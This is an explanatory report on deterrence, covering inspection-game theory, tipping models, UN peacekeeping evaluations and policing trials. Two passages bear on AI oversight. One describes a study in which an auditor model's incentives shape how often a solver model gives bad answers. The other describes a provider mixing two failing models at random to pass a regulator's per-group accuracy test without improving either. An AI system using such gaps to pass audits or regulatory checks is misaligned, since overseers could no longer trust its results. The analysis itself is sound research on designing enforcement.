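# Does sustained, credible enforcement deter better than token presence? The evidence, and what it means for enforcing limits on AI

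## What deterrence is, and how token and sustained enforcement differ

Deterrence means preventing a person, firm or state from doing something by making them expect that it will fail or do them more harm than good. Police forces, factory inspectorates, peacekeeping missions and arms-control agencies all try to deter. Governments that want to limit who may buy advanced AI chips, or what AI developers may build, have the same task. Many people who design enforcement believe that a large, lasting presence that is ready to act deters violations, and that a token presence achieves little. Does the evidence support this belief?

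A dozen unarmed observers on a ceasefire line are a token presence. They patrol in daylight and send notes on what they see to a headquarters abroad. If one side moves its guns forward at night, they only have the power to report it. A brigade on the same line, with orders to stop anyone who crosses and funding for ten years, is sustained enforcement. In industry, an official who visits a plant once with a questionnaire is a token presence, while an inspectorate that returns every month, unannounced, and can shut the plant down is sustained enforcement.

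"Token presence" here means a deployment or inspectorate with too little capacity, time or authority to stop or punish a violation by itself. "Sustained enforcement" means enforcement with enough of all three to detect violations and act on them repeatedly.

### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from Cold War strategy. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished deterrence, a threat that keeps an adversary from starting something, from "compellence", a word he coined for a threat that makes an adversary do something. He illustrated the difference with two cars. If I park across your path, I only have to sit still, and you decide whether to collide. If you want to make me move, you have to drive at me so fast that only I can prevent the crash, and that threat is harder to arrange and harder to believe.

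A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent one needs a deadline, or else, as Schelling puts it, "tomorrow never comes". Compellence often requires punishing the target until it yields, so the enforcer must be able to sustain the punishment for that long. The target also needs a believable assurance that the pressure will stop once it complies.

Schelling argues that getting someone to stop what they are already doing shares some features of compellence. An inspectorate that arrives after firms have been breaking a rule for years therefore has a harder job than one that was there from the start, even with the same staff and powers. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020), a guide for military readers, cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. A matching figure for deterrence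 is harder to calculate because there is so little to count when deterrence succeeds.

Deterrence by denial makes an act unlikely to succeed, as when a customs officer opens every crate. Deterrence by punishment imposes a penalty afterwards, as when a prosecutor fines the exporter two years later. Mazarr, in *Understanding Deterrence* (2018), reports that most classic studies treat denial as more reliable. An attacker can see troops in its path, but may doubt that the defender would accept the losses that retaliation brings. Those studies are about war between states, and the point applies only partly to regulation. A regulator loses far less by imposing a fine than a government does by going to war, so a firm has less reason to doubt the threat.

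Capability is the enforcer's actual power to carry out its threat, and credibility is the target's belief that the enforcer will do so. An enforcer may have the power but not be believed, or be believed only because it bluffs well. Mazarr argues that the outcome depends more on the target's perceptions than on the objective balance of strength, and cites Japan's leaders in 1941, who talked themselves into believing they could win. A government may also be so convinced it has to act that almost no threat will deter it. Whether a rule holds therefore depends on more than the strength of enforcement.

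A mandate is the formal authority that defines what an enforcer may do, including whether it may use force or impose penalties. For peacekeepers it is usually a UN Security Council resolution, and for a regulator it is a statute.

Criminology adds three terms for the sanction itself. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, defines certainty as the probability of a legal sanction given that someone commits the crime, severity as how onerous the sanction is, and celerity as how soon it follows. (The research favours certainty: the chance of being caught deters far more than the size of the punishment, according to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research arm of the US Department of Justice.) Nagin also points out that certainty is a product of several probabilities, one for each stage between the act and the penalty. In the simplest case:

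chance that a violation brings a penalty = chance of detection × chance of a penalty once detected

An inspectorate that detects half of all violations and penalises one in five of those it detects punishes 10 percent of violations. Doubling either rate raises that to 20 percent. Nagin warns, however, that equal changes at different stages need not deter equally, so this calculation gives a violator's odds of punishment but doesn't predict how the violator will respond.

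### Four features that "credible enforcement" combines

The United Nations has endorsed a version of the popular claim. In August 2000 a panel led by the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi reviewed the peacekeeping failures of the 1990s for the United Nations (2000). It concluded that good intentions could not replace "the fundamental ability to project credible force", but added that force alone cannot create peace. That November the Security Council resolved to give its operations "clear, credible and achievable mandates" and recognised the importance of a credible deterrent capability, according to a United Nations (2000) press release.

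"Credible force" is a compound, though. An enforcement effort has at least four features:

- Size: how many soldiers, officers or inspectors there are, and with what equipment, relative to the territory or industry they cover.
- Duration: how long they stay, and how long the target expects them to stay.
- Authority to act: what the mandate allows them to do about a violation, from writing a report to using force or closing a plant.
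- Follow-through: how often they actually do it.

Any one of these can change without the others changing. Three inspectors who can revoke a licence are a small presence with strong authority, while ten thousand soldiers who may fire only in self-defence are a large presence with very little authority over anyone else's conduct. A well-staffed agency with all the powers it needs may still never fine anybody. The claim that sustained, credible enforcement deters better than token presence is therefore four claims, and evidence for one does not establish the rest. A trial that doubles police patrols for three months tests the effect of size but not of authority, because the officers could already make arrests before the trial.

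A larger force may deter better only up to a point. *Understanding Deterrence* and a longer RAND study, *What Deters and Why* (2018), both conclude that a defender need not be able to win the local fight. Often it needs only enough forces on the ground to rule out a fait accompli, a gain taken so fast that the defender must accept it or suffer heavy losses to reverse it. Some strategists go further and defend tripwire forces, which are too small to hold their ground and are deployed because their deaths would draw in a larger response. A larger force can also be dangerous, because, as Mazarr notes, forces sent to deter can convince the other side that an attack is coming and so bring on the war they were supposed to prevent.

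Duration matters because a firm that knows the inspectors will leave in March can postpone its violations until April. But some of the good behaviour may outlast the enforcers, an effect known as residual deterrence. Where it is strong, a short effort repeated now and then could achieve much of what a permanent one would. Strategists hope for something similar between states. They distinguish immediate deterrence, which tries to prevent a particular attack in a crisis, from general deterrence, which is steady and long-term. In Mazarr's account, general deterrence aims to make restraint a habit.

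Follow-through is the easiest feature to overlook because it doesn't appear on an organisation chart. Schelling described how an intruder can exploit a lack of follow-through with "salami tactics". The intruder begins with a violation too small to provoke a reaction, then enlarges it in steps, none of which seems worth a fight. The enforcer's commitment looks weaker each time it lets a step pass.

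UN peacekeeping is an example of authority without much follow-through. The Security Council had authorised missions to use force, including deadly force, to protect civilians. *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014), by the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services, counted 507 incidents involving attacks on civilians in the Secretary-General's reports from 2010 to 2013. Missions reported an immediate response, political or military, in 101 of them, or 20 percent. The rate ranged from 68 percent for the mission in Abyei, an area that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, to under 10 percent for those in Haiti and South Sudan. The mission in South Sudan reported no response during the deadliest episode, attacks on towns in August 2011 that killed about 600 people, but afterwards it began daily air patrols and increased its military presence.

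Peacekeepers almost never used force, even when they were at the scene. OIOS attributed this partly to a double chain of command, in which national contingents answered to their own capitals as well as to the mission. Missions also thought they had too few resources to meet force with force, and soldiers feared penalties if their use of force was later judged inappropriate. One interviewee's remark, that there are "penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction", became widely used in policy discussions, according to the International Peace Institute's *OIOS Factsheet* (2020).

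The UN's peacekeeping department objected that the evaluation had narrowed the protection of civilians to the use of force and left out the host state's responsibility. The objection was reasonable, and OIOS itself credited the missions with preventing much harm by peaceful means. The 20 percent figure also mixes unwillingness to act with a shortage of peacekeepers, because in most of the incidents none were at the site or reached it during the attack. The finding about peacekeepers who were present but did not use force is better evidence on follow-through. OIOS returned to the subject in its *Inspection of the performance of missions' operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018), after reviews in 2014 and 2017 had both identified non-response as a central issue.

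### Why deterrence is hard to measure

The list of 507 incidents has another limitation, which affects nearly all research on deterrence. It includes only attacks that happened, so it leaves out any that armed groups called off because peacekeepers were nearby.

When deterrence works, there is no event to record. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, contrasts this with coercion, where observers can see a state back down. The absence of an attack doesn't show that deterrence worked, because the other side may never have planned one. Mazarr writes that the Soviet Union could have seized Norway at almost any time during the Cold War and held back because of the larger ramifications. That may well be right, but the Soviet Union would also have left Norway alone if it had never wanted it. The problem also distorts which cases scholars study. Freedman, in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy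 and Research* (2021), observes that instances of immediate deterrence dominate the empirical literature. These are by definition crises, in which deterrence is "barely working at all", so a sample of them will make deterrence look weak.

Selection also biases comparisons, because enforcers go where violations are worst. The Brahimi panel noted that the UN missions of the 1990s tended to deploy where no side had won and where at least some of the parties were not serious about ending the conflict. If we compare those places with quieter ones that never received a mission, peacekeepers will seem to be associated with violence. Criminologists had the same problem. Nagin explains that studies in the 1960s and 1970s that compared crime and punishment across US states could not tell cause from effect, because crime rates influence sanctions just as sanctions influence crime. Selection can also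 make enforcement look more effective than it is. If the states that accept inspections are mostly those that meant to keep the rule anyway, inspections will get credit for compliance that would have occurred without them.

Stronger enforcement also uncovers more wrongdoing, and most records count only the wrongdoing that someone found. Suppose an industry commits 100 violations a year and inspectors detect 20 percent, so the record shows 20. The government then strengthens the inspectorate. Firms respond by cutting their violations to 60, but inspectors now catch half, so the record shows 30. Recorded violations have risen by 50 percent even though actual violations have fallen by 40 percent. When a government cuts its inspectors, recorded violations can fall while actual violations rise.

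| | Real violations | Share detected | On record |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| After strengthening | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| After cuts instead | 150 | 10% | 15 |

A count of detected violations cannot show by itself whether enforcement deters, because it equals real violations multiplied by the share detected. The count rises whenever detection grows by a larger factor than violations shrink. In the example, which uses invented numbers, violations fall to 60, so any detection rate above one third makes the count higher than before.

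### Which studies can help

Random assignment deals best with selection. If a lottery decides which streets get extra patrols or which plants get extra inspections, the trouble in those places cannot be the reason the enforcers came. Random assignment does not solve the problem of detection, so a good trial also needs an outcome that does not depend on how hard the enforcers look, such as pollution readings or hospital admissions. Where nobody can run a lottery, researchers look for an abrupt change in enforcement that was unrelated to the level of violations. Statistical comparisons of countries or conflicts can adjust for measured differences, but unmeasured ones can still bias the results. Histories cover few cases, but they sometimes include evidence, found in no dataset, of what the would-be violator wanted and why he held back.

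The rest of the report starts with formal models because they predict which of the four features should matter and when. It then covers trials in policing, probation and the inspection of firms, which offer the cleanest comparisons. The evidence on peacekeeping, troop deployments and arms control comes next. It is weaker on cause and effect but more relevant to restraining armed groups and states. The report then turns to limits on AI: export controls on chips, rules for developers, and proposals for agreements between governments.

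## What formal models predict about inspection and punishment

Formal models reduce enforcement to a few numbers: what a violator gains, how likely the violator is to be caught, and what each side stands to lose. They can show which of the four features (size, duration, authority and follow-through) ought to matter and when, but they can't measure how much a real inspectorate deters.

### When a violation pays

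Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. On this view a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from using the same time and resources in another way. For someone who cares only about the average result:

a violation pays when gain > chance of punishment × penalty

An exporter who stands to make $1 million on an illegal sale and has a 10 percent chance of being punished will go ahead unless the penalty is at least $10 million. If the chance rises to 50 percent, a $2 million penalty is enough.

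In this formula, deterrence depends only on the product of the chance of conviction and the size of the penalty. Becker concluded that a government could cut the chance of conviction almost to zero, raise the penalty to match, and deter as many offenders for less money. Catching and convicting people is expensive because it takes police, judges and juries, whereas a fine mostly just transfers money. By this reasoning, a token inspectorate backed by ruinous fines would deter as well as a large one backed by smaller fines.

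That conclusion requires offenders to be neutral or averse to risk, and Becker doubted that they were. Judges believed that offenders respond more to a change in the chance of conviction than to an equal change in the punishment, and early estimates for seven US felonies were usually consistent with this. In his model, this pattern means that offenders like risk, so halving the chance of conviction and doubling the penalty would increase crime. The later research that NIJ summarised also suggests that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Penalties are also limited because a firm cannot pay more than it owns.

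### The inspection game

The chance of punishment depends partly on what violators do, because police relax when drivers slow down. Becker's condition instead takes that chance as given, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaves as if he were alone until he finds a footprint.

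The simplest version of his argument has one firm and one inspector, who choose at the same time. A firm that violates gains 1 if the inspector stays away and loses F if the inspector comes. The inspector loses c by inspecting and loses L, which is larger than c, if a violation goes undetected.

| | Inspector comes | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Firm violates | Firm −F, inspector −c | Firm +1, inspector −L |
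| Firm complies | Firm 0, inspector −c | Firm 0, inspector 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the inspector always comes, the firm complies, and the inspector no longer has a reason to come. Once inspections stop, the firm violates and the inspector returns. The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side randomizes at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. Let q be the inspection rate and v the violation rate.

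The firm is indifferent when (1 − q) × 1 = q × F, so q = 1/(1 + F).

The inspector is indifferent when c = v × L, so v = c/L.

When the penalty F is 4, the inspector visits 20 percent of the time. If the government raises F to 9, the inspector visits 10 percent of the time. Firms violate just as often as before, because their violation rate is c/L, which doesn't depend on F. If an inspection costs 1 and a missed violation causes a loss of 10, firms violate 10 percent of the time under either penalty.

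Tsebelis showed that paying people to obey also leaves the violation rate unchanged and lets the police inspect less. To reduce violations, a government has to change the inspector's incentives. In the example, it could cut the violation rate from 10 to 5 percent by halving the cost of inspections or by doubling the agency's loss from a missed violation.

This result depends on inspectors noticing that violations have fallen and inspecting less. Tsebelis accepted that a heavier penalty reduces violations in the short run, before the police adjust. If a legislature sets the number of inspections without regard to the violation rate, the chance of punishment is fixed and Becker's condition applies. The empirical support is also limited. Tsebelis cited a 1978 review by Nagin, which found the evidence too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime, but called this support indirect. Selection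 bias or offenders' ignorance of the penalties can hide a real effect in such studies.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to training language models. One model, the solver, answers a programming problem, and a second, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answer. Heavier penalties for bad answers again lower the equilibrium rate of auditing and leave the rate of bad answers unchanged. But the paper also finds that players who adjust gradually will not, in general, settle into the mixed equilibrium. Tsebelis had argued that even short-sighted players who switch to whichever option has the higher payoff would reach it.

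Their version also penalizes the auditor for challenging a sound answer. Suppose the auditor gains 10 for a correct catch and loses 1 for each audit. In equilibrium, the solver gives bad answers 10 percent of the time if there is no penalty for false alarms, and 40 percent of the time if the penalty is 5. The peacekeepers in the OIOS evaluation had much the same incentives as an auditor who is penalized for false alarms and loses nothing by keeping quiet.

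Agarwal and colleagues responded to the instability by adjusting the rewards of both models throughout training. In tests on a small language model, this cut false answers on programming benchmarks by as much as 52 percent. That reduction came from the whole training method, so it doesn't by itself confirm the prediction about penalties.

### Inspectors who cannot relax

Tsebelis concluded that the police cannot sustain an inspection rate above the equilibrium. The public would stop breaking the law altogether, and the police would then relax because they saw no reason to keep inspecting.

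Suppose, however, that the inspector cannot cut back on inspections, because a statute fixes their number or the government has already paid for ten years of them. If F is 4 and the inspector commits to inspecting 21 percent of the time, a firm that violates expects 0.79 × 1 − 0.21 × 4, or −0.05, so it complies. The inspector also does better. In the mixed equilibrium it loses 1 per firm in each round, partly on inspections and partly through violations it misses. Under the commitment it loses only the 0.21 it spends on inspections, because firms comply.

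This is the formal case for a mandate that requires an enforcer to act rather than merely permitting it to. An inspector bound by such a mandate makes 21 inspections where an unbound one makes 20, but violations fall from 10 percent to zero because firms know the bound inspector will not cut back. Commitment also makes heavier penalties useful again. If F rises to 9, a binding inspection rate of 11 percent is enough to deter violations. Defenders of tripwire forces rely on similar logic, because such a force is meant to leave its government little choice but to respond.

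Such a commitment is hard to keep, though. An inspectorate that deters everyone finds no violations, so its budget looks like waste, which creates pressure to cut it. A one-year appropriation that the legislature can cancel is a weak commitment to inspect, whatever powers the statute grants.

### How a temporary surge can have a lasting effect

*The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) starts from the problem that punishment is scarce. When many people break a rule at once, each of them makes the others less likely to be punished.

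Suppose ten firms can each gain 1 from a violation, and they keep the gain even if caught. The penalty is 2, and the enforcer can punish three firms per round. If all ten violate, each has a 30 percent chance of punishment, so the expected penalty is 0.6. That is less than the gain, so they keep violating. If only one firm violates, the enforcer is certain to punish it, and the penalty of 2 exceeds the gain, so no firm would violate alone.

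| Firms violating | Expected penalty, capacity of three | Expected penalty, capacity of six |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 1.71 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 or fewer | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The same enforcer and firms therefore have two stable outcomes, since either every firm violates or none does. Temporarily raising the enforcer's capacity to six moves the firms from the first outcome to the second. With all ten violating, the expected penalty rises to 1.2 and firms start to comply, which makes punishment more likely for the rest. The enforcer can then return to a capacity of three, and compliance will hold unless seven firms break the rule together.

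In this model, a surge has a lasting effect only if it continues until the old capacity is enough to deter the remaining violators, and extending it beyond that point adds nothing. If the surge ends while eight firms are still violating, the expected penalty drops to 0.75 and the firms that had stopped have reason to start again. If it ends when five are left, the expected penalty is 1.2 even with the old capacity, and those five will stop too.

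The model also implies that token presence can't be recognised from the number of inspectors alone, because the same three inspectors who fail when everyone is violating succeed when everyone is complying. Having fewer inspectors still reduces the margin of safety. If the government cuts capacity from three to one after the surge, compliance holds from day to day, but three firms acting together can now break it.

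More capacity can also mean less punishment over time. Without the surge, the enforcer punishes three firms every round indefinitely, whereas with it the enforcer punishes at most six for a short time and then none. Kleiman and Kilmer say this depends on potential offenders being "sufficiently deterrable".

An enforcer may not need the surge. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a summary for the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes two people, Al and Bob. Complying costs each of them $10, and the penalty for violating is $15, but the enforcer can punish only one of them per round. If both violate, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both violate. If the enforcer announces that it will punish Al when both violate, Al complies, because he would otherwise lose $15 for certain. Bob is then the only possible violator, so he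 complies too. Kleiman argues that ranking people this way could in theory control any number of them, because nobody wants to be the first violator on the list.

The scheme fails if Al violates anyway, out of ignorance or bravado, because that uses up the only punishment and Bob can then violate without being punished. It also works only if everyone knows the ranking and believes it. Kleiman's report to the US Justice Department, *When Brute Force Fails*, therefore stresses telling offenders directly what will happen to them and concentrating enforcement on particular offences, offenders, times and places.

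Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, independently found that several equilibria arise when an enforcer chooses its resources in advance and cannot easily change them afterwards. The tipping model differs from Tsebelis's game because its enforcer has this fixed capacity. The police in Tsebelis's game cut back as soon as violations fall, so the effect of a surge would wear off. The enforcer in the tipping model keeps its three inspectors, which is in effect a modest commitment.

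### Watching past violators more closely

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why firms often obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. Many US states cap the fines, for example at $5,000 a day, so regulators cannot follow Becker's advice to raise them. In Harrington's model, regulators divide firms into two groups. They seldom inspect the lenient group, and they move any firm they catch breaking the rules there into a strict group with more inspections and higher fines. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has a chance of returning to the lenient one.

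*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model on 114 students. In the lenient group, the chance of inspection was 20 percent and the fine was 50. In the strict group, the chance was 50 percent and the fine was 300. A firm whose compliance costs 200 per period faces an expected fine of only 150 in the strict group, so by Becker's condition it should violate there.

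The prospect of release to the lenient group can make a firm in the strict group comply even when the fine alone would not, an effect that economists call leverage. Cason and Gangadharan's students faced a 10 percent chance each period that the sequence would end, which works like a 10 percent discount on the future. Violating in the strict group for ever then costs a firm 1,500. Complying there until release, and violating only in the lenient group, costs about 877 if an inspector who finds the firm compliant releases it 90 percent of the time, so the firm complies. If the release rate is 10 percent, the same strategy costs about 1,737, so the firm violates in the strict group too.

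Leverage produces only partial compliance. This firm violates whenever it is in the lenient group, where it spends about 69 percent of its time in the long run. That is still better than spreading the same number of inspections evenly. The scheme inspects the firm in about 29 percent of periods, and a uniform inspection rate of 29 percent with a fine of 300 would produce an expected penalty of about 88 and no compliance.

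The students responded in the direction the model predicts, but much less sharply. For a compliance cost of 200, the model predicts that everyone in the strict group violates when the release rate is 10 percent and that nobody does when it is 90 percent. The students violated in 49 percent of their choices at the 10 percent rate and 37 percent at the 90 percent rate. They were more likely to choose the profitable option when its advantage was large, and often missed it when the advantage was small. An earlier experiment by Clark and colleagues, which used more neutral wording, produced similar results for a comparable case.

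If firms behave like the students, raising the inspection rate from 20 to 21 percent will not turn widespread violation into perfect compliance, so a committed inspector needs to set the rate well above the threshold. The experiment tests only the violator's side of Tsebelis's game. Because the inspection rates were fixed and no participant played the inspector, it cannot show whether inspectors relax when violations fall.

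Harrington's puzzle, high compliance under weak penalties, has explanations besides his own. *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* proposes that the US Environmental Protection Agency tolerates some violations in exchange for more compliance elsewhere. Cason and Gangadharan point out that firms may also comply to protect their reputation or because their managers are honest. Observing high compliance under weak penalties doesn't show which explanation is right, so field tests of escalating scrutiny are needed.

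### When joining is voluntary

In the models so far, targets cannot opt out. But states can decline to sign a treaty, and companies can stay out of a market or refuse to join a certification scheme. A voluntary regime must therefore leave members better off complying than cheating, and leave honest members better off inside than outside. The second condition is harder to meet when the regime sometimes punishes the innocent.

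Suppose an honest member gains B from membership, net of compliance costs, but the regime mistakenly imposes a penalty P on it with probability w. Cheating adds g to a member's payoff but raises the probability of the penalty from w to p.

Cheating does not pay when (p − w) × P > g.

Honest members stay when w × P < B.

Workable penalties therefore lie between g/(p − w) and B/w.

Suppose g is 10, B is 5, p is 45 percent and w is 5 percent. The penalty has to be above 10/0.40, or 25, to stop cheating, and below 5/0.05, or 100, to keep honest members in. Any penalty between 25 and 100 meets both conditions.

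If the regime punishes 15 percent of honest members, the lower limit rises to 33.3 and the upper limit falls to 33.3, so no penalty works. The same happens if w stays at 5 percent but worse detection lowers p to 15 percent, because both limits are then 100. In general, a workable penalty exists only if p/w is greater than 1 + g/B. With these numbers, a cheat must be more than three times as likely as an honest member to be punished. A regime that doesn't meet this condition can't fix the problem by raising the penalty. It has to detect more cheating, punish fewer honest members, or offer its members more.

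*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem for companies that sell AI services. The regulator sees only how a system behaves on a sample of tests. It sets licence terms so that providers who break the rules expect to lose money by entering the market, while compliant ones expect to profit. The paper proves that such terms exist only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. Convex here means that any random mixture of two systems that fail the rule also fails it.

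Some reasonable rules do not meet this requirement. Suppose a rule requires more than 70 percent accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 90 percent for the first group and 60 for the second, another scores the reverse, and both fail. A provider who picks between them at random for each query scores 75 percent for both groups and passes, without improving either model. The regulator can close this gap by tightening the rule, but then it also turns away some providers who deserve a licence. Singh and colleagues note that checklists with several requirements are prone to this problem even when each requirement is enforceable on its own.

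### What the models assume

These results all assume that violators have a fair idea of the risk. In the committed inspector example, a firm that thinks the inspection rate is 5 percent when it is really 21 percent expects to gain 0.75 from a violation and goes ahead. Visible inspections and clear warnings can therefore deter more than extra inspections that nobody hears about. Violators can also overestimate the risk, so an enforcer that looks more active than it is may deter them with few inspections until they learn the truth.

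The models also assume that violators weigh expected gains against expected losses. *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* shows how this assumption can fail when people are desperate. In its model, falling below a certain level of resources is disastrous. Someone about to fall below that level may rationally steal even though the expected payoff is negative, because success would keep them above it and punishment would leave them hardly worse off. A firm close to bankruptcy may be in a similar position, in which case a larger fine would do little to deter it.

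Above all, most of the models assume that the enforcer is willing to punish. In Becker's formula, Kleiman and Kilmer's account of capacity and Harrington's model of transfer between groups, punishment follows automatically once the enforcer has caught a violator and has the capacity to punish. Tsebelis's game gives the enforcer its own interests. If the inspector loses less from a missed violation than from an inspection, it never inspects and the firm always violates, however large F is.

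## Randomised trials of policing and probation

From October 1972 to September 1973, police in Kansas City, Missouri, varied routine patrol across 15 beats to test whether it prevented crime. Researchers matched the beats into five groups of three with similar crime, income and population. In each group, officers entered one beat only to answer calls, patrolled another with the usual single car, and patrolled the third two to three times as much as usual. *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) found no significant effect on burglary, robbery, car theft or vandalism. The researchers used police records and also surveyed about 1,200 households about crimes against them.

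Kelling and colleagues had warned against concluding that police presence makes no difference, but many readers did so anyway. With five beats in each condition, only a large effect would have been noticeable. Police cars still entered the beats without patrols to answer calls, and drove along their boundaries. The department had also suspended a first attempt in August 1972, partly because officers were breaking the experiment's rules. In *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, Nagin, Solow and Lum (2015) report the criminologist Lawrence Sherman's later judgement that such flaws rule out concluding that presence has no effect, but they remain sceptical of random patrol.

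### Concentrating the police

An average Kansas City beat covered about two square miles and held nearly 10,000 people, so even three cars would rarely be on any particular corner. Crime is concentrated in much smaller areas than a beat. In Minneapolis, half of the calls to the police came from 3 percent of places, according to *Frequency Vs. Length of Hot Spots Patrols* (Williams and Coupe, 2017).

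Sherman and the criminologist David Weisburd therefore chose 110 small clusters of addresses there, known as hot spots, and randomly assigned half of them to extra patrols for a year from December 1988. Police were present in the treated hot spots for about 15 percent of the high-crime hours, against 7.5 percent in the others. Sherman and Weisburd (1995) found in *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"* that calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. The researchers' observers found disorder half as often in the treated hot spots as in the others.

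Summer holidays and a rush of calls disrupted the trial's patrols, so the police fully carried out the plan for only six and a half months, according to CrimeSolutions' *Minneapolis Hot Spots Experiment*, a profile on a US Justice Department site. The researchers analysed four periods and preferred the one that ended in July, which leaves some doubt about the exact size of the effect.

Kansas City made the larger proportional change, from no patrol to triple patrol, while Minneapolis only doubled patrol. A model by Nagin and colleagues explains why the smaller change could deter more crime. An offender takes an opportunity only if the risk of being caught is below some limit. Suppose the limit is 20 percent, a city has ten trouble spots where the risk is 15 percent, and the police can add either one percentage point at every spot or ten points at one. If they spread the extra patrol, the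 risk rises to 16 percent everywhere and offenders still take opportunities at every spot. If they concentrate it, the risk at one spot rises to 25 percent and offenders avoid that spot. Real offenders have different limits, so spread patrol should deter a few of them, but perhaps too few for an experiment with 15 beats to detect.

Many later studies support concentrating police in small areas. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (2019), a Campbell Collaboration review of 65 studies, 27 of them randomised trials, found that crime fell at the targeted places and that nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, reanalysed 53 of the studies and estimated an average reduction of 16 percent, compared with 8.1 percent under the older statistical method. Their method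 compares changes in counts directly. For example, if crimes fall from 100 to 80 in the treated places and from 100 to 95 in the others, the treated places have 80 crimes where 95 would have been expected, a reduction of 16 percent.

The true effect may be smaller. By the older measure, randomised trials showed an average effect of 0.109 standard deviations, compared with 0.171 for non-randomised studies. A stricter review of randomised trials, which Braga and Weisburd also cite, found about 0.05. Braga and Weisburd had helped to run some of the studies they pooled, though they report these less favourable figures. *The effects of community-infused problem-oriented policing in crime hot spots* (Taylor, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared a problem-solving programme with standard patrol at 102 hot spots in two US cities and reported no main effect.

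### Where the crime goes

Most of these trials treated a few dozen places, but in Bogotá, Colombia, researchers randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled policing, better municipal services, both or neither. Officers visited the policed streets six times a day for roughly 15 minutes each time, according to *Micro Places*, a summary from the policing research centre CEBCP. Security on those streets improved. However, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017; revised journal version 2021) also measured crime on all the surrounding streets and found that property crime had moved there.

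The direct effects were modest and imprecise. Blattman and colleagues could rule out that the two programmes reduced total crime by more than 2 or 3 percent, but they found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5 percent across the city. One interpretation they offer is that someone with a lasting motive, such as a thief who needs money, will go to another street, while an assault that police prevent in the heat of the moment may never happen.

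The Bogotá trial covered only one city, and its result conflicts with the reviews. But it is one of the few trials large enough to measure displacement well, and displacement matters more as a programme grows. A city that adds patrols to its 50 worst streets may still have thousands of others where burglars could go instead.

### Patrols without arrest powers

Most patrol trials do not test the effect of officers' authority, but one in the English city of Peterborough came close. It added patrols by police community support officers, who wear uniforms but carry no weapons and have few powers of arrest. *"Soft" policing at hot spots* (Ariel, Weinborn and Sherman, 2016) assigned 34 hot spots to the extra patrols and 38 to a control group. The treated hot spots received about 37 minutes of these patrols a day and the controls 16, while patrols by fully empowered constables were equal in both.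 Over 12 months, the treated hot spots had 39 percent less reported crime than the controls and 20 percent fewer emergency calls.

This result is compatible with the idea that enforcers need authority, because support officers look much like constables from a distance and can summon one by radio. The trial shows that the person on the spot doesn't need the power to arrest when others nearby have it. It didn't test whether an unarmed patrol would deter offenders who knew that nobody would come to help it, which was closer to the position of some UN missions.

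*Addressing the treatment as assigned assumption in field experiments* (2025) reports that in another trial, one group of control hot spots accidentally received more police presence than the treated ones and had significantly less crime. This suggests that presence itself matters, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison in Peterborough because the extra presence was not assigned at random.

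### How long to stay and when to return

Sherman's 1990 review of 18 police crackdowns supplied the terms researchers still use to describe how a crackdown's effect changes over time. Crime usually fell at first, which he called initial deterrence. The effect then often decayed before the crackdown ended. In some cases, a residual effect outlasted the police presence. Sherman therefore suggested that rotating short crackdowns among places might prevent more crime than one long crackdown.

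Sorg, Haberman and colleagues found the decay he described when they reanalysed foot patrols in Philadelphia. In beats where officers patrolled for 22 weeks, the deterrent effect weakened during the patrols. One likely reason is that people learn the real risk of being caught. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) describes a publicised crackdown on drunken driving that reduced offences until the public realised that this chance was still low. Offending then returned to its earlier level.

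Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues tested rotating checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan and reported the results in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2019). Some police stations always held their night-time sobriety checks at the best location, while others moved them among three. The trial measured accidents, which, unlike arrests, do not rise just because police look harder for drunk drivers. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17 percent and night deaths by 25 percent, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The researchers found evidence that drivers learned where the police were and responded strategically.

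Drivers can easily avoid a permanent checkpoint if it never moves, so constant presence does not necessarily deter best. Rotating checkpoints works only as long as drivers expect another one somewhere, which means the police have to keep the programme running while they change its location. In Kleiman and Kilmer's tipping model, by contrast, a surge can end once enough violators have stopped. Neither the Philadelphia nor the Rajasthan result establishes whether a population has reached that point.

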